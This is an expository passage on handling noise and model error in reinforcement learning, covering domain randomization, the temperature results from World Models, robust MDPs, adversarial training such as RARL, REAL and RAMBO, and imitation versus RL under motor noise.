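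Randomizing parameters isn't always necessary. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) transferred policies to a four-legged Laikago robot without it, across several gaits and speeds, and recommends using it only when tests between simulators show a need. Which parameters are varied can matter more than how much. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies failed on the real robot when training varied the usual joint parameters, such as inertia and motor strength. They worked once training also covered a wide range of static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome to start moving. Noise alone might not have fixed this parameter mismatch.

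*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that increasing randomization made a driving policy more robust but eventually limited its performance, because the policy became too cautious.

### Adding randomness to a learned model

A learned model that predicts a distribution can supply its own noise, and an engineer can increase that noise beyond the level learned from the data. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) tested this on a task in the video game Doom where the agent dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average above 750.

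"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) first recorded 10,000 runs of random play. One network learned to compress each image into a short code, and a recurrent network learned to predict a mixture of Gaussians for the next code, along with whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small linear controller entirely inside the recurrent network's simulation of the game.

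A temperature parameter, τ, sets how random the model's samples are. In the usual version of this technique, the program raises each mixture weight to the power 1/τ, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and multiplies each variance by τ. At τ = 1 the model's predictions are unchanged. If the model gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting, that chance rises to about 13% at τ = 1.15 and falls to about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1.

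The table gives average scores, with the spread over runs. The scores in the real game come from 100 runs.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random actions in the game. In a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at τ = 0.1 the model was almost deterministic and its monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the samples never reached the part of the mixture in which fireballs appear. A model that returns only the most likely outcome similarly leaves out the rare one that matters.

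The model already produced fireballs at τ = 1.00, so the improvement from 1.00 to 1.15 has a different cause. In early experiments, the agent had found ways to move that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear as they formed. The controller could read the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find. Extra randomness makes a trick less reliable if it depends on a precise sequence of predictions. At τ = 1.30, the average score in the game fell but scores varied much less, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe the strategy as less risky.

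The difference between 868 and 1,092 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from lucky runs alone. But these runs don't show how much the scores would vary if the team trained the controllers again. The team can't use scores in the model to choose the temperature, since those scores fall as it rises. Choosing it requires testing the controllers in the real game, and similar tests with a robot may be expensive or dangerous.

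A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked whether adding Gaussian noise to a deterministic network would work just as well. The table doesn't show whether it would, but the fork example suggests that this approach is limited. If a deterministic model predicts 0, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 will almost never produce −1 or +1. Adding a little noise to an image without a fireball will not usually create one. Gaussian noise might still disrupt tricks that depend on exact predictions.

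### Planning for the worst case

Choosing a noise level requires some idea of how random the real system is. A robust Markov decision process needs only a range. It replaces the transition function with an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition functions considered possible, and looks for the policy with the best result under the worst of them:

max over π of min over P in the set of V(s; π, P),

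where V(s; π, P) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π and the environment follows P. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, describes this as a game between the agent and an adversary that picks P.

The game is easiest to solve if the adversary can choose separately for every state and action, a condition called (s, a)-rectangularity. The value of a state then satisfies

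V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s')V(s')],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for that state and action. A program can start with any values and apply this equation repeatedly until they settle, as in an ordinary decision process. Under this condition, some deterministic policy is always among the best. If the adversary has to choose before it sees the action, the agent may do better by randomizing.

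For example, suppose a robot can try a shortcut that is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or take a longer route that is always worth 8. In 20 trials the shortcut succeeded 18 times. The estimated probability of success is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.067, so an engineer might allow for any probability from 0.77 to 1. The shortcut is worth 9 on average under the estimate but only 7.7 in the worst case, so the robust policy takes the longer route. If the real probability is 0.9, the robust policy gets 8 per attempt when it could have averaged 9.

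With 180 successes in 200 trials, the lower limit rises to 0.86 and the worst case is now worth 8.6, so the robust policy takes the shortcut. The shortcut is as random as before, but the engineer knows its success probability more precisely. A robust policy built this way is therefore cautious about epistemic uncertainty but not about well-measured noise, which MOPO's penalty on predicted spread does penalize.

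MOPO's theory is closely related to robust decision processes. If the true next-state distribution can differ from the model's by a total variation distance of at most u, the worst case lowers the expected future value by at most γuV_max. MOPO's theoretical penalty equals this maximum, while a robust decision process calculates how much the change could lower the value in each state.

Letting the adversary choose separately in each state can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a drone flies to a point and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A leg takes 12 minutes against the wind and 8.5 minutes with it, so the round trip always takes 20.5 minutes. An adversary that can choose the wind separately for each leg will make it blow against the drone both times, and the trip will take 24 minutes. If the battery lasts 22 minutes, the robust policy won't attempt a flight that is always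 possible. The calculation treats a fixed but unknown parameter as if it could change at every step, which is the reverse of the error in using domain randomization on the ledge.

### Training against an adversary

Solving the robust equation exactly is usually impossible for a robot with continuous states. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced RARL, a method that trains a second policy to play the adversary. They reasoned that errors in a simulator often act like extra forces. For instance, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference is equivalent to a force on the foot against the direction of motion.

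The adversary observes the same state as the main policy and applies forces at chosen points, such as the foot of the hopper or the torso and feet of the half-cheetah. Its reward is the negative of the main policy's reward. Training alternates between the two policies, improving one while holding the other fixed. Without this alternation, the main policy could learn to handle only one adversary's pattern of forces.

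Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm, TRPO, without an adversary. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2D, the RARL policies got higher average rewards, which also varied less between training runs. On the easier InvertedPendulum task, the two methods did about equally well. These tests included no disturbances, so they show only that the adversary improved learning. In other tests, RARL policies coped better with changes such as different masses and friction. Neither result directly measures performance under random process noise, which, unlike an adversary's disturbances, isn't chosen to make the policy fail.

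*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared disturbances from a trained adversary with random ones on a simulated racing car. The adversary's disturbances were stronger, provided a more useful training signal, and could force the car into a wall. Random disturbances seldom expose such weaknesses. If a crash requires three hard pushes in a row and each has a probability of 0.1, only one attempt in 1,000 will cause it. Agents trained with both an adversary and risk aversion had substantially fewer catastrophes than agents trained without an adversary.

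The force limit serves as the uncertainty set, and it is hard to choose. Suppose the robot from the earlier example crosses a ledge 30 cm wide by walking down the middle. With random gusts, it has a 95% chance of completing 20 steps. An adversary that can push it 16 cm will knock it off every time, so the robot cannot learn to cross. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success and that very large forces make training unstable. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier adversarial methods assume someone has chosen a suitable set, and proposes a method meant to work even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

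Training can still fail with a reasonable limit. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites later studies that found RARL could be unstable or fail to converge even in linear systems with quadratic costs, where ordinary control theory gives an exact solution.

An adversary can also act on a learned model. In Foffano's method, REAL, the adversary chooses which of three networks in an ensemble predicts each transition. For the machine whose five networks estimated growth factors from 0.9 to 1.3, an adversary like this could pick 1.3 at every step, so the policy would learn to correct deviations firmly. Foffano tested REAL on Frozen Lake (a small grid world), Cartpole and Pendulum, and concluded that REAL led to better policies than treating the learned model as correct.

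The networks in REAL learn by minimizing squared error, so in the fork they would all predict 0 and the adversary would have no harmful prediction to choose. RAMBO, another method from 2022, gives the adversary more freedom by retraining the model to lower the policy's predicted return, while a second term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the recorded transitions. Like MOPO and MOReL, RAMBO is designed for fixed datasets, but it needs no separate estimate of uncertainty.

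### Learning from an expert in a noisy simulator

Noise also affects which training method works best. Many robots have to act on camera images, but the simulator they train in provides the exact position and speed of every joint. A common shortcut is to train an expert policy on this full state, then train a second policy to imitate the expert using only images. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with reinforcement learning directly from images.

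On three simulated walking and running tasks without process noise (a two-legged walker, a humanoid and a dog), imitation with DAgger reached the best final performance in less computing time than reinforcement learning. In DAgger, the student acts and the expert labels each state the student reaches with the correct action.

The team then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog. Reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and outperformed it at the higher levels. Giving the policy up to four recent images instead of two sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not imitation.

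Song and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which each observation is misleading with probability δ. If the dynamics are deterministic, the student can work out the current state from earlier observations and its own actions, so one bad image does little harm. Their limit on the student's loss contains a small term of order δ and the term

2H√S · (8δ)^(L/2),

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and L the number of recent observations the student uses. With H = 100, S = 100, δ = 0.001 and a highest possible return of 1, this term falls from 0.13 with four observations to 0.001 with six.

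Random dynamics make old observations less useful. In the extreme case, where every step moves the system to a completely random state, past observations give no information about the current state. The student then misidentifies some states no matter how many images it receives, and if the expert uses a different action in every state, the student takes a wrong action each time it does so. Reinforcement learning can instead find actions that work reasonably well for all the states that fit the image.

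The experiments support this explanation only in part. Song and colleagues trained networks to estimate the state from different numbers of images and measured how much the estimates changed. Adding motor noise had little effect on this measure, and the measure did not predict which tasks reinforcement learning would do well on. The comparison used simulated Gaussian motor noise and five training runs per setting.

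In another test, researchers trained experts with motor noise between 0.1 and 0.5, then trained students to imitate them in an environment where the noise was 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. This is probably because an expert used to strong noise acts similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two of those states makes a smaller mistake. The extra noise in the expert's training did not help when the environment had no motor noise.
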